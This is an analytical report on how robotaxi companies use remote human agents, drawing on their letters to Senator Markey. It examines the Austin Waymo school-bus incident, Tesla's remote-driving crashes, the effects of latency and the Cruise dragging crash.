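Waymo gives collisions and other emergencies to a group within remote assistance called the Event Response Team. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) describes resolving such events as the team's primary purpose. The team's members all work in the United States, and Waymo describes them as its most senior and experienced agents. They deal with police and riders, collect data for reports to regulators and arrange towing. Much of this work is not remote assistance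 in SAE's sense, because the agent is talking to people rather than advising the ADS. Waymo still includes the team in the 70, so fewer than 70 agents may be available to advise the cars.

Only specially trained members of this team can use the 2 mph tool for moving a car off a fast road. Waymo designed it for a car that has stopped in the lane beside the shoulder. At that speed, the car takes about eleven seconds to travel ten metres, which is slow with traffic approaching, but staying in the lane could be worse.

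Waymo told Markey that, as of February, nobody had used the tool outside training. It has had less reason to use it since November, when it stopped carrying passengers on freeways. The Bulgarian newspaper Сега reports in *Waymo спря безпилотните таксита след инциденти* (2026) that Waymo's freeway tests continue with trained specialists behind the wheel. These specialists could presumably move a stopped car themselves.

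### Five other designs

Of the six other companies that answered Markey, five describe systems like Waymo's, in which a person advises and the ADS drives. The sixth, Tesla, lets its agents drive the car directly as a last resort. The table summarises their letters.

| Company | Who proposes the plan | Who approves it | What happens without help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora (trucks) | Agent offers information or advice | ADS acts on it only if it finds a safe way | Truck makes a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway |
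| May Mobility | ADS or agent | Agent approves the ADS's proposals; ADS validates the agent's suggestions | Withheld as confidential |
| Motional | ADS, though the agent may suggest an alternative | Agent, then ADS as it carries out the plan | Car remains stopped; staff may go to it |
| Nuro | Not specified; agent gives "limited, structured input" | ADS can override unsafe input | Car comes to a safe state if it loses its connection |
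| Zoox | Agent may suggest a path | ADS decides whether and how to follow it | Car can pull over without a connection |

The two ways of dividing the work can lead to different mistakes. An agent who devises a path may overlook something the car's sensors have detected, while one who approves the car's own plan may accept it too readily, especially if the last fifty plans were sound. May Mobility requires approval only for proposals that may take the car outside its "pre-approved driving behavior". Approving one lifts a restriction that the designers chose, so it deserves more thought than a routine confirmation.

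In their letters, Nuro, Motional and Zoox explain what their cars can do without a connection. Interiano covers a wider case in Aurora's letter, which says the truck must remain safe if a specialist does not respond "for whatever reason". A specialist may be busy with another truck while the connection still works, and a system that reacts only to a lost signal would not detect this. Motional's design also limits the danger because its cars usually stop or slow to a very low speed before an agent becomes involved.

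Zoox links remote assistance to fleet management. The company tracks how busy its agents are across its centres, and if they are too busy, it can bring in more agents, transfer sessions or reduce the number of robotaxis available. Fewer cars on the road should mean fewer requests, but longer waits for riders. Zoox also says that its assistance team "monitors" the fleet, but that individual agents are not involved until a car requests help. This sounds more like checking the state of the fleet than watching each car drive.

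Only Motional gives figures for how its requests have changed. Unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% by March 2026, a drop the company attributes to better lane changes and other avoidance skills. Motional doesn't disclose the total number of interactions, so we can't tell whether its cars need less help overall.

### Training, shifts and fatigue

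Six of the seven companies told Senator Edward J. Markey that they check applicants' driving records or require clean ones, while Motional mentioned only background checks in its letter. Waymo also tests colour vision and spatial recognition, and requires upper-intermediate English (level B2) from its agents in the Philippines. Those agents hold Philippine driving licences and learn the road rules of the places where the cars operate. Markey's office reports in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) that Motional exempts a few agents from its licence requirement because a physical disability prevents them from getting one.

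Training generally moves from the classroom to supervised practice. Waymo's trainees shadow working agents, use simulations built from recorded events and spend supervised time on the live tools. They must pass a test for each type of request, and all agents recertify every six months. Waymo says it instantly decertifies agents who make a mistake and gives them remedial training. Motional's programme takes about 60 days and includes practice on a closed course. May Mobility lets trainees assist real vehicles on private roads before they do so on public ones. When one of its agents handles a request badly, the company turns the event into a simulation for later training.

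Waymo and Motional both measure the speed and quality of their agents' work. Speed matters because a stopped car may be blocking a lane. But an agent who knows a manager is timing her may spend less time on an unclear picture, so a company needs to give accuracy more weight.

Remote agents' working hours vary a good deal between companies. Aurora's agents work 12-hour day or night shifts, four days one week and three the next. Waymo gives examples of nine-hour shifts, including one from 9 p.m. to 6 a.m. May Mobility's shifts last eight and a quarter hours, including a half-hour lunch and a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked, which leaves just under seven hours of work. Tesla's agents typically spend seven and a half hours in the seat, with two 15-minute breaks and a half-hour lunch, and work at most five days in a row. Motional, Nuro and Zoox give no shift lengths.

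A long shift with occasional requests may be less tiring than a shorter one with constant requests, so shift length alone is not enough to rank the companies. Still, a twelve-hour night shift needs stronger evidence that it is safe than an eight-hour day shift does. Aurora provides fatigue training, gives tired staff time off, and tells agents to leave their desks during breaks. May Mobility asks agents before each shift whether they are rested and sober, and managers make their own assessment. At Waymo, a tired agent can log out and receive no requests until she reconnects. This is easy to use, but it relies on agents noticing their fatigue and being willing to report it.

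AVSC published its best practice on training in August 2026, after the companies had written to Markey, so their letters describe programmes that predate it.

### What the audit checked

Most of these descriptions come from the companies themselves. Waymo is the main exception, because TÜV SÜD, a testing and certification company, audited its remote assistance programme in 2025. Waymo (2025) announced that the audit had confirmed its policies and practices followed the AVSC best practice on remote assistance. The auditors examined training and how staff applied it, and spent several days observing work at a remote assistance site. According to Waymo's letter, they also assessed cybersecurity and whether the agents' activities counted as assistance rather than remote driving.

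An outside check of that last question is useful, but the audit supports Waymo's account of its training and procedures more than its claim that the ADS refuses unsafe suggestions. Waymo's summary includes no figures for how often agents were wrong or how often the cars followed bad advice. An auditor could measure how often the cars follow bad advice by giving the ADS deliberately wrong answers in simulation, including some about lanes and signals as well as paths with a cyclist in them.

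Markey had asked each company for crashes and near misses in which remote assistance played a part. Motional reported none. Interiano, answering for Aurora, repeated that its specialists only advise and that the ADS remains in control. May Mobility and Zoox referred him to their federal crash reports, and Waymo withheld its internal records as confidential. Markey's office doubts the companies' assurance that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, citing a federal investigation into a Waymo that passed a stopped school bus after an agent gave it incorrect information.

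## A wrong answer from a remote agent: the Austin school bus, January 2026

The federal investigation that Markey's office cites concerns an empty Waymo in Austin, Texas. On 12 January 2026, the car stopped for a school bus and queried a remote agent about whether the bus had its signals on. The agent gave the wrong answer, and the car drove past while children were boarding. Nobody was hurt. Before the agent answered, the automated driving system (ADS) had worked as Waymo intends by detecting an ambiguity, stopping and requesting help.

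### Six vehicles pass the bus

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is an independent federal agency that investigates transport accidents and recommends changes but cannot impose them. The main public record of the Austin incident is the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers*, dated 3 March 2026.

At about 7:55 a.m., in daylight and clear weather, a school bus heading west on East Oltorf Street stopped in the right-hand lane to pick up pupils. Its red lights were flashing, and its two stop arms, folding stop signs on the driver's side, were extended. The street has two through-lanes in each direction, no central divider and a 35 mph limit. Texas law requires drivers to stop for a bus showing these signals and stay stopped.

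The Waymo was approaching the bus from the opposite direction, in the left-hand eastbound lane, and was the first vehicle to stop. While it was stopped, three passenger vehicles passed the bus in the lane beside the Waymo, and the ADS sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another vehicle passed in the lane to the Waymo's right. Then an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind the Waymo did the same. Altogether, six vehicles passed the bus, five of them presumably driven by people.

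The written account does not give the delay between question and answer, or describe what the agent could see. The NTSB has not determined a probable cause, so any explanation of the error is still analysis and not an official finding. The headline of School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) therefore overstates the agency's findings. In September 2026 the NTSB's page on the case still had only the March text, and the agency appears to have published no further document on the incident. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected a final report 12 to 24 months after the inquiry opened in January.

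The agent was in the United States, so the mistake cannot be attributed to Waymo's use of agents in the Philippines, which has drawn much criticism. A single case isn't enough to tell which group makes more mistakes.

### An earlier fault that looked the same

Cameras on the Austin Independent School District's (Austin ISD) buses had been catching Waymos illegally passing stopped buses since the start of the school year. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), a letter from its lawyers dated 20 November 2025, counts 19 violations, or about 1.5 a week. In one, a Waymo drove past a stopped bus moments after a student had crossed in front of the car, with the student still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon. Four days later, Topka (2025)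 asked in an email from NHTSA, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, whether the company had done so. It had not, and Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that it declined to.

Waymo traced these incidents to its software. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains that the company had designed the ADS to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release of 20 August 2025 changed how the ADS predicted other road users' intentions. As a result, an ADS that was stopping for a school bus sometimes treated itself as blocking the bus and drove on to clear the road, although the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out. Waymo installed a fix between 5 and 17 November and filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles in December. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

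Koopman asked whether the violations were an old problem or a new one. According to the filing, the behaviour had not appeared before the August release, which supports his warning that miles driven safely on earlier software may not predict how a new version behaves around school buses.

The January violation was the same but had a different cause. The car stopped, requested help from a remote agent, and left after the agent told it, in effect, that it didn't need to wait. Whether the software or the agent was at fault, a camera on the bus would show a Waymo that stops or slows and then drives on. Nobody can therefore tell software mistakes from human ones using the district's count, without Waymo's logs.

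This makes the later incidents hard to interpret. Five of the 19 violations counted by the district came after a letter of 5 November in which Waymo said that software updates were in place, but some of those cars may not have had the fix yet. That explanation no longer applied by 1 December, when another Waymo passed a school bus. The district told Fox Business, in *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars*, that the bus had been stopped with its lights flashing for nearly a minute. The NTSB lists a further incident on 14 January, involving a bus on a special-needs route. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports another on 25 March, while children were boarding, which the agency added to its inquiry.

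In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, a review of whether a remedy worked, covering 2,895 Waymos. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports NHTSA's statement that most of the incidents happened after Waymo finished installing the remedy. NHTSA has not yet established why. The remedy may have been inadequate, agents may have given more wrong answers, or there may be a third fault.

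Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March 2026", according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because schools close for much of the summer and a violation leads to a citation only if someone detects it. Koopman notes that Austin's buses have enforcement cameras, whereas reports from Atlanta depended on bystanders. The anonymous blog Bot Mutiny reports in *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) that NHTSA's own incident total is confidential.

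### Why the car had little reason to refuse

Waymo emphasises that its cars can reject an agent's advice. This did not help on East Oltorf Street, probably because the agent's answer, "no", contained no path that the ADS could check for obstacles. As in the example of the cones, the ADS could compare the answer only with its own estimate, which had been too uncertain to act on.

A small calculation shows how weak that comparison can be. Suppose that agents answer this question correctly 99% of the time, whichever answer is right. The figure is invented. Let p be the ADS's own estimate, before it asks, of the probability that the signals are on. After the agent answers "No", Bayes' rule gives the new probability as

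0.01p ÷ (0.01p + 0.99(1 − p)).

| Estimate before asking that the signals are on | Estimate after "No" |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1% |
| 80% | 4% |
| 95% | 16% |
| 99% | 50% |

An ADS that is nearly certain the signals are on has good reason to discount the agent's "No", but it had little need to send the question. An ADS that puts the probability at 50% has no such reason, so the "No" cuts its estimate to 1%, and a program that simply acts on the likelier answer will drive past the bus.

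Whether 1% is low enough depends on how much worse it is to go when the signals are on, which puts children at risk, than to wait when they are off, which delays a few people. If the first mistake is a thousand times worse, the car should go only when the probability that the signals are on is below about 0.1%. One "No" brings the probability that low only if the ADS's estimate was below about 9% before the answer. On these assumptions, a single answer from a very good agent is not enough to release the car when the ADS's own estimate is uncertain. The NTSB has not published the ADS's estimate on 12 January, or the rule it used to decide whether to move after the answer.

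The calculation also favors the agent by assuming that her mistakes are unrelated to what the software finds difficult. Both rely on the car's cameras, so glare or an awkward angle that confuses the software may confuse her too. Her accuracy on the questions she receives could therefore be well below her accuracy on school buses in general. Strobing lights are an obvious possible cause of such shared errors, since a lamp looks dark between flashes. *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026) reports that Waymo and the district met in December to discuss collecting data on "various light patterns and conditions", which is consistent with this explanation but does not confirm it.

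The wording of the question may have contributed to the error. "Is this a school bus with active signals?" combines two questions, and "No" could mean that the vehicle was not a school bus or that its signals were off. The traffic may also have misled the agent. Four vehicles had passed the bus before she answered, and a person glancing at the scene could easily take that as a sign that passing was allowed.

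The ADS could still watch for a collision. Waymo says in its recall filing that the sensors for detecting pedestrians "remained fully functional" while its cars drove past stopped buses. This helps protect a child who is already in view. But drivers have to stop for a school bus largely because of the children they can't see yet, such as one about to step out from in front of it. If the sensors detect nothing in the way, a check for obstacles would let the car pass the bus even though it should stop.

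### Did the agent share in the driving?

Koopman had set out his argument about remote agents a month before the NTSB published its account. In outline, it has four steps:

1. Driving includes working out what the road requires, such as whether a traffic light is red, as well as steering and braking.
2. An agent who tells the car the colour of the light does some of that work.
3. A person can be a driver without direct control of the wheels. For decades the accelerator pedal has been only one of many inputs from which a computer sets the torque.
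4. The agent therefore performs part of the driving, which raises questions about her qualifications, her licence, the law she works under and who is accountable for her mistakes.

Koopman says a reported Waymo mishap involved a remote agent's answer about a traffic light. He accepts that Waymo's agents are not teleoperators in the full sense.

The companies reply that the ADS alone performs the driving task. Waymo told the Senate that its car is "always in charge of the dynamic driving task" and that agents "provide guidance". Koopman answers that being in charge of a task is different from doing all of it. But the companies have the better case on the definitions. Under J3016, an answer like the agent's counts as remote assistance. Shi and colleagues' proposed test gives the same result, because the "No" presumably entered the software at the Sense stage.

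The Austin case strongly supports Koopman's second step. The ADS had correctly kept the car still, and it drove on after a person misidentified what was in front of it. His comparison with the accelerator is less convincing. Someone pressing a pedal sees the result and can lift her foot a moment later, whereas the agent in Novi gave a one-word answer and could not brake the car. A worker directing traffic at roadworks can also wave a car forward by mistake, and few people would call him its driver, though they might well blame him for a crash.

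So one can reject the label and still accept most of what Koopman wants from it. Agents who answer questions like this one do safety-critical work, so they need suitable training, and someone has to be accountable for their errors, whether or not the law calls them drivers. Koopman writes that what matters is whether the robotaxi and its assistant are acceptably safe together.

NHTSA had already taken that approach in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter it sent Waymo 40 days before the incident. It first asked Waymo to describe the role of remote assistance around stopped school buses. It also asked for the criteria by which "either the ADS or remote assistance" determines that a car may proceed, and for video of any remote assistance involved in an incident. Repeating that the ADS always drives would not have fully answered the first request.

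### What could have kept the car still

One remedy is to ask a second agent and let the car pass the bus only if both agents, without seeing each other's answers, say the signals are off. In the example above, a second independent "No" would cut the probability from 1% to about 0.01%, low enough for the car to go. Real agents would be less independent because they would be looking at the same video.

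The extra work would be modest. Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, told CBS News that Waymo's cars handle "thousands of school bus encounters weekly" (*NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*). If there were 5,000 a week and each needed a second opinion that took 30 seconds, agents would spend about 42 more hours a week, compared with the 11,760 hours that 70 seats provide when staffed around the clock. But most of that work would fall in the few hours when children travel, and cars would wait longer behind buses whose signals were off.

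A more cautious default would keep the car stopped until the ADS detected that the lights were off and the arms folded, or that the bus had left, and no agent could release it sooner. This would probably have prevented the January violation in exchange for a short wait. But if the bus broke down, or the software kept misreading its lights, the car could block the lane until Waymo's roadside staff arrived. It might also block the bus. Waymo had a sensible reason for designing its cars to keep out of the way of buses, but the autumn incidents happened when the software prioritized that over staying stopped. The default would therefore need a rule for which takes priority.

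Waymo could also have the ADS reject any answer that conflicts with its sensor data. This needs no extra staff, but it would remove much of the benefit of having agents, who are useful partly because they can correct the software when it mistakes an empty bag for an obstacle. It seems better for the ADS to accept a "Yes" at once, since the worst result is an unnecessary wait, and require stronger evidence before acting on a "No". Even this fails when the ADS is too uncertain about the bus for the answer to conflict with its own assessment. The car could keep checking the bus after moving off, and on 12 January the stop arms were still out as the car passed. But a car that stops partway past the bus may block the place where the children want to cross.

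Better evidence would help with all of these. School Bus Fleet describes a system from HAAS Alert that lets buses send warnings to approaching vehicles through a transponder. An ADS that received such a warning would not have to rely on its cameras alone. School districts would have to equip their buses, though, and an ADS could not infer anything from the lack of a warning from an unequipped bus. Koopman suggests using bus-tracking apps to keep Waymos away from buses, which would lengthen some trips, or putting safety drivers in the cars, which would remove much of the point of a driverless taxi.

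The district's remedy, keeping Waymos off the road for just over eight hours every school day, would have removed the hazard while it was in force. Waymo would also have lost its morning and evening commute trips, and riders would have moved to cars with human drivers. Austin officials blame human drivers for the vast majority of the city's thousands of stop-arm violations, but human drivers also cover the vast majority of the miles. Peña is confident that Waymo does better than people around school buses, while Koopman roughly estimates that it may do ten times worse. Settling this would require counting how often Waymos and human drivers each meet a stopped bus, and how often each drives past one.

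## Tesla's remote driving and the effect of delay

Tesla has run a robotaxi service in Austin since June 2025. Its remote staff can move a car themselves as a last resort, whereas the agent in Michigan could only answer a query from the car. When someone drives a car remotely, a delay of a few tenths of a second affects how soon it can turn or stop.

### What Tesla told the Senate

In a letter to Markey signed on 26 March 2026, Karen Steakley, a policy director at Tesla, describes operators who watch a queue of help requests and connect to a car only when software assigns them to it. Requests come from riders or from the automated driving system (ADS). Operators can talk to riders, lock or unlock the doors, restart the car's systems and change its destination. They can also advise the ADS, change the car's path, or move the car a short distance forwards or backwards.

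If nothing else works, the operator may briefly take direct control, which SAE calls remote driving. Steakley writes that this can begin only at 2 mph or less, and that the car then limits its speed to 10 mph. Elsewhere in the letter, she writes that direct input starts only when the car is stationary. The difference hardly matters to anyone near the car, but an auditor would need to know which rule the software enforces.

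Tesla lists several other safeguards:

- The software limits acceleration as well as speed.
- It checks the quality of the connection and the health of the car's systems before accepting commands.
- It may withhold some functions from the operator, depending on the car's situation.
- Operators log in with a hardware security device, and the connection is encrypted.
- Tesla logs every remote action and audits a selection of sessions each week.

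Steakley does not say how good the connection must be, or what the car does if it worsens while someone is driving it remotely. Checking the connection only at the start is not enough, because mobile networks can change quickly and a car at 10 mph travels about four and a half metres a second.

Tesla has remote driving so that an operator can promptly move a car out of what Steakley calls "a compromising position", without waiting for a first responder or a Tesla employee to reach it.

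The letter has no answers to Markey's questions about how often staff intervene, how long signals take, and which crashes or near misses involved remote staff. Steakley says answering the remaining questions would reveal trade secrets. By then, Tesla had reported to the federal government two crashes that happened while a remote operator was in control, but the public could not read the descriptions in those filings.

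### Three crashes with an operator in control

Companies must report certain ADS crashes to NHTSA. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) reports that Tesla was the only ADS operator to redact every crash description, until it released all 17 in May 2026. Those descriptions and a later filing include three crashes that happened under remote control.

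The first crash happened in Austin in July 2025. The car would not move forward under its automated driving system (ADS), so a safety monitor, an employee riding in the car, requested support. A remote operator took control, accelerated and turned left, and the car mounted the kerb and hit a metal fence at 8 mph. Electrek's coverage of the May release reports an injury that did not require a hospital stay.

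In January 2026, also in Austin, a monitor asked for help with navigation. The remote operator took control while the car was stopped, drove straight ahead and hit a temporary barricade at a construction site at about 9 mph. The impact scraped the front-left fender and tyre, and Tesla reported no injuries. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* reproduces Tesla's filing on the crash.

According to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*, neither car had passengers and both had a safety monitor behind the wheel. Tesla's stated reason for remote driving, that it avoids waiting for an employee to arrive, doesn't fit these two cases well, because each car already had an employee in it with a direct view of the road.

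The third crash happened in Houston in May 2026. A Tesla had stopped on a dead-end residential road and needed help to get out. The car went onto a grassy slope and struck what Tesla described as a hidden tree stump while the operator was trying to recover it. Electrek gives the speed as 2 mph and reports property damage, but no injuries and no tow.

In the Houston filing, Tesla entered the driver type as remote for the first time in 22 reports. In describing the same event, however, it wrote that a "remote assistance operator" was supporting the ADS, which suggests advising rather than driving. A search of the driver-type field alone would find only one of the three crashes.

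None of these accounts gives delay as a cause. If the stump was hidden, a faster connection would not have revealed it. A fence and a barricade are much easier to see. A late correction could have contributed to those crashes, but so could a narrow camera view or a misjudgement.

Companies don't file crash reports for successful remote interventions, so Electrek's observation that every intervention in a crash report ended in a collision doesn't show how safe remote driving is. Calculating a crash rate requires the number of takeovers. Electrek cites about 16 active cars in Austin, seven in Dallas and three in Houston. If each of those 26 cars had needed one takeover a week from July 2025 to May 2026, operators would have crashed about once in 400 takeovers. With one takeover a month, the rate would be about one in 95. Both takeover frequencies are invented, and the fleet may have changed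 size over that period.

Three of 22 crash reports is a large share if remote driving is as rare as Tesla says, especially since other drivers caused many of the remaining crashes. But operators take over only when a car is already in trouble, so some extra risk per mile is to be expected. Markey's office found that all seven companies withheld how often their staff intervene, and it considers this especially concerning in Tesla's case because Tesla's staff can drive the cars. According to Futurism, Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, explains the secrecy by saying that disclosure would show "how not-capable these systems really are". Tesla could test her explanation by publishing a count of its takeovers, which would reveal very little about how its software works.

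### How far the car goes before it responds

Latency is the time a signal takes to travel one way. During that time the car keeps moving, covering a distance equal to its speed multiplied by the delay. At 10 mph, or about 4.5 metres per second, a car travels 1.3 metres in 300 milliseconds and 2.2 metres in 500.

Sending the picture to the operator is only the first part of the delay. The operator then has to notice the hazard and react, and the command has to travel back before the car can brake. Motional told Markey's office that information takes 300 milliseconds to travel from its cars to its agents and 80 milliseconds to travel back. The first figure is presumably higher because video contains far more data than a command. Motional does not drive its cars remotely, but its figures can be used in an example. Suppose the operator reacts in one second and the car brakes at 6 metres per second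 squared, which is firm braking on a dry road.

| Speed | Picture reaches operator | Operator reacts | Command returns | Car brakes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 mph | 0.3 m | 0.9 m | 0.1 m | 0.1 m | 1.3 m |
| 10 mph | 1.3 m | 4.5 m | 0.4 m | 1.7 m | 7.8 m |
| 30 mph | 4.0 m | 13.4 m | 1.1 m | 15.0 m | 33.5 m |

The totals come from unrounded distances. A driver in the car, with the same reaction time, would avoid the two signal delays and stop in 6.1 metres from 10 mph or 28.4 metres from 30 mph.

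An extra 1.7 metres at 10 mph can be enough to cause a collision. If a pedestrian steps out at the shortest distance in which a driver in the car could stop, the remote operator's car hits him at the full 10 mph, because its brakes have not yet begun to act. In the same situation at 30 mph, the remote operator's car begins to brake before it reaches him, but still hits him at about 17 mph. Tesla's speed limit therefore does not remove the effect of delay, but it does limit the harm, because the energy of an impact rises with the square of the speed. A car has one-ninth as much energy at 10 mph as at 30 mph.

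### The delays companies report

Markey asked for average and worst-case delays. The table combines the companies' letters with figures they later gave his office.

| Company | Typical one-way delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 150 ms from US centres, 250 ms from abroad (medians) | None given |
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Motional | 300 ms from car to agent, 80 ms back | None given |
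| Nuro | 200 ms | None given |
| Zoox | None given | 333 ms |
| Tesla | None given | None given |
| Aurora | None given | None given |

These figures cannot be used to rank the companies, because each may have measured delay between different points. Leaving out the time needed to compress and display video, for example, makes the delay look shorter. The longest delays also matter more to a remote driver than the typical one. May Mobility's worst-case delay is at least three and a half times its usual delay, and a driver used to the usual delay would brake or turn too late.

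Waymo told Markey that distance matters much less than network layout, since its US centres have the same delay despite being over 1,000 miles apart. Markey's office replies that Waymo's own figures for its overseas agents undermine this. A signal travels through optical fibre at roughly 200,000 kilometres a second, so it takes at least 55 milliseconds to cover the about 11,000 kilometres between California and the Philippines. Distance could therefore explain about half of the extra 100 milliseconds, and the network presumably explains the rest.

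Aurora and Tesla both left the question about delay unanswered, but Tesla's omission is more serious because its operators steer and brake remotely. Interiano says that Aurora's trucks do not allow remote control. Markey's office cites 2019 research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, so outsiders need to know Tesla's delay to judge how cautious its 10 mph limit is.

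### Why advice tolerates delay

When a car is stopped, delay only makes it wait slightly longer. If the agent needs five seconds to study the scene, the extra 200 milliseconds for a signal's round trip to a Philippine centre adds 4% to that time. Waymo gives delay as its reason for avoiding remote driving, which it calls "far more sensitive to latency" than advice.

Zoox makes a stronger claim, that its car would not act on guidance based on an old picture if the guidance conflicted with reality or presented a safety risk. This is less plausible for a question about a traffic light, because the light may change after the agent looks and the ADS may be unable to read it. May Mobility guards against old instructions simply by preventing the car from carrying out expired commands. The company does not give the time limit, which could reasonably be much longer for a lane closure than for a traffic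 light.

Markey's office asks whether delay could explain the wrong answer about the Austin school bus. It probably doesn't, because the stop arms were out throughout and should have been visible even in a picture half a second old.

### When remote driving is suitable

Hans and Walter assess remote driving and remote assistance for a driverless truck that travels between depots, mostly on highways. They consider six layers of driving conditions, from the road to the mobile network. Remote driving works best at roadworks and crash scenes, where temporary signs and markings may contradict the permanent ones. A remote driver can interpret the scene and drive through it, or continue for miles where lane markings are missing. A remote assistant can help the ADS past one local problem at a time.

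Remote assistance works better than remote driving where the network is poor, and for decisions such as rerouting a truck around a storm. Neither is much use when other road users move suddenly, because a person rarely has time to take over, so the ADS has to handle those situations by itself.

The comparison is based on reasoning about one trucking service, not on trials. Hans and Walter also leave open when a person can safely take over a moving vehicle, although taking over in motion is a large part of the advantage they claim for remote driving. Tesla's operators lose that advantage because they have to wait until the car is stationary or nearly so. The January crash, which scraped a fender, happened at a construction site, where Hans and Walter expect remote driving to be most useful. One minor crash does not refute that expectation, but it shows that a human who understands roadworks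 can still drive into them.

They also describe shared control, in which the vehicle checks a remote driver's commands and its emergency braking can override them. Steakley does not mention such a check under direct control. If Tesla's cars had one in Austin, it did not prevent them from hitting the fence or the barricade.

Brettin and colleagues discuss the risk that the connection fails in a place the ADS was not designed for, where nothing may be able to stop the car properly. Better mobile coverage makes this less likely, but a company cannot guarantee a network it does not control.

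They propose to allow remote operation only where the vehicle can still reach a minimal risk condition without the connection. A dedicated system on the vehicle could do this, since it would only need to stop the car safely, not complete the trip. In their example, an ADS can drive on a highway in dry weather, and a remote operator can also drive in rain because the stopping system works in rain. Neither may drive in snow. An authority could then permit the service in summer and refuse it in winter.

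The proposal applies to remote assistance as well as remote driving. Its drawback is that companies could no longer rely on remote staff to resolve every situation the ADS cannot handle. Brettin and colleagues acknowledge that the stopping system would amount to Level 4 automation, so it would be hard to build. Other researchers they cite suggest keeping a clear corridor ahead of the car in which it can brake, or planning routes with good network coverage and slowing down when the connection weakens. These measures are easier to adopt, though the corridor protects people in front of the car more than those behind it.

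Tesla's 10 mph limit makes the condition easier to meet. On the figures above, a car that loses its connection at that speed can stop in under two metres, and nearby drivers have probably already seen it standing still. That may be safe enough on a quiet street, but not if the car has just pulled into a junction or across a tram line, where stopping leaves it in the way of faster traffic. The places where Tesla permits remote driving therefore matter as much as the speed, and Tesla has not published them.

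### Clearing the road sooner

Suppose a car is blocking a lane and the nearest employee is 20 minutes away. A remote driver who moves it within two minutes spares other drivers 18 minutes of queues and awkward overtaking, and may let an ambulance through. On a fast road, moving the car may also prevent a serious rear-end crash. A company that forbids remote driving has to accept longer blockages or find another way to prevent them.

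Remote driving would keep most of its benefit at speeds below 10 mph. Moving a car 30 metres takes about 7 seconds at 10 mph and 34 seconds at 2 mph, so the slower car still saves nearly as much time over waiting for an employee. It also has one-twenty-fifth of the energy if it hits something. Waymo has a tool for moving a car off a fast road, which it has not used, and limits it to 2 mph. Tesla's two faster crashes, at 8 and 9 mph, were close to the maximum speed it allows. A lower limit would keep a car in the path of traffic for longer when it crosses a busy junction, but Tesla could allow a higher speed there as an exception.

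A lower limit would not have prevented the Houston crash, which happened at 2 mph, though the low speed helps to explain why the damage was minor. Remote driving also creates a security risk, because a hacker who gained access to an operator's controls could move the car directly. May Mobility says its agents have no access to the systems that steer and brake. Tesla's login checks and encryption reduce the risk, and its speed limit should reduce the harm if they fail, as long as the car itself enforces the limit.

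The case for remote driving is therefore strongest when a stopped car is in immediate danger or is blocking people who cannot easily get round it. Tesla says it can already restrict an operator's functions according to the car's situation, so it could allow direct control only in those situations. On a dead-end residential road in Houston, it could probably have waited for someone to walk over the grass first.

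## Moving or staying put after a crash or at an emergency scene

Moving a stopped car quickly is safe only if nobody is under it or in its path. On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise hit a woman in San Francisco and stopped. The car's software then pulled it over with her trapped underneath. In January 2026, a Waymo struck a child in Santa Monica and stayed in its lane until a remote agent directed it to the kerb. Five weeks later, another Waymo blocked an ambulance heading to a mass shooting in Austin, and a police officer got in and drove the car away.

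### A twentieth of a second in San Francisco

The Cruise car was empty. At about 9:29 p.m. it was crossing Market Street beside a Nissan when the Nissan's driver hit a woman who was crossing against the signal. The impact threw her into the Cruise car's lane, and the driver fled. Cruise later hired a law firm, Quinn Emanuel, to examine what it had told regulators, and an engineering consultancy, Exponent, to find the technical cause. Cruise (2024) filed both reports with the CPUC. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, merged their timelines, which give this sequence after the Cruise car reached her:

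| Seconds after impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The front bumper hits the woman at 18.6 mph, and the software records a side impact |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over, dragging her |
| 3.8 | A wheel spins because her body is resisting the car's movement |
| Within 5 | Remote staff in Arizona connect to the car |
| 5.8 | The software detects that the wheels are turning unevenly and begins to stop the car |
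| 8.8 | The car stops for good, about 20 feet further on |

After a collision, Cruise's automated driving system (ADS) could make an emergency stop or pull over to the outermost lane, depending on what the car had hit, where on the car the impact was and how severe it seemed. The software located the impact using tracking data from the moment before. At that moment, the woman was so close that the lidar sensors, which measure distance with lasers, detected only her raised leg, bent out towards the next lane. The software calculated that she was beside the car and selected the pull-over response.

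The car should still have stayed where it was after that choice, because it was already in the outermost lane. But its map mislabelled the edge of the lane, so the ADS searched for a better place to stop. Exponent treats the misjudged impact as the root cause of the movement and the map error as a contributing factor. It found no hardware failure.

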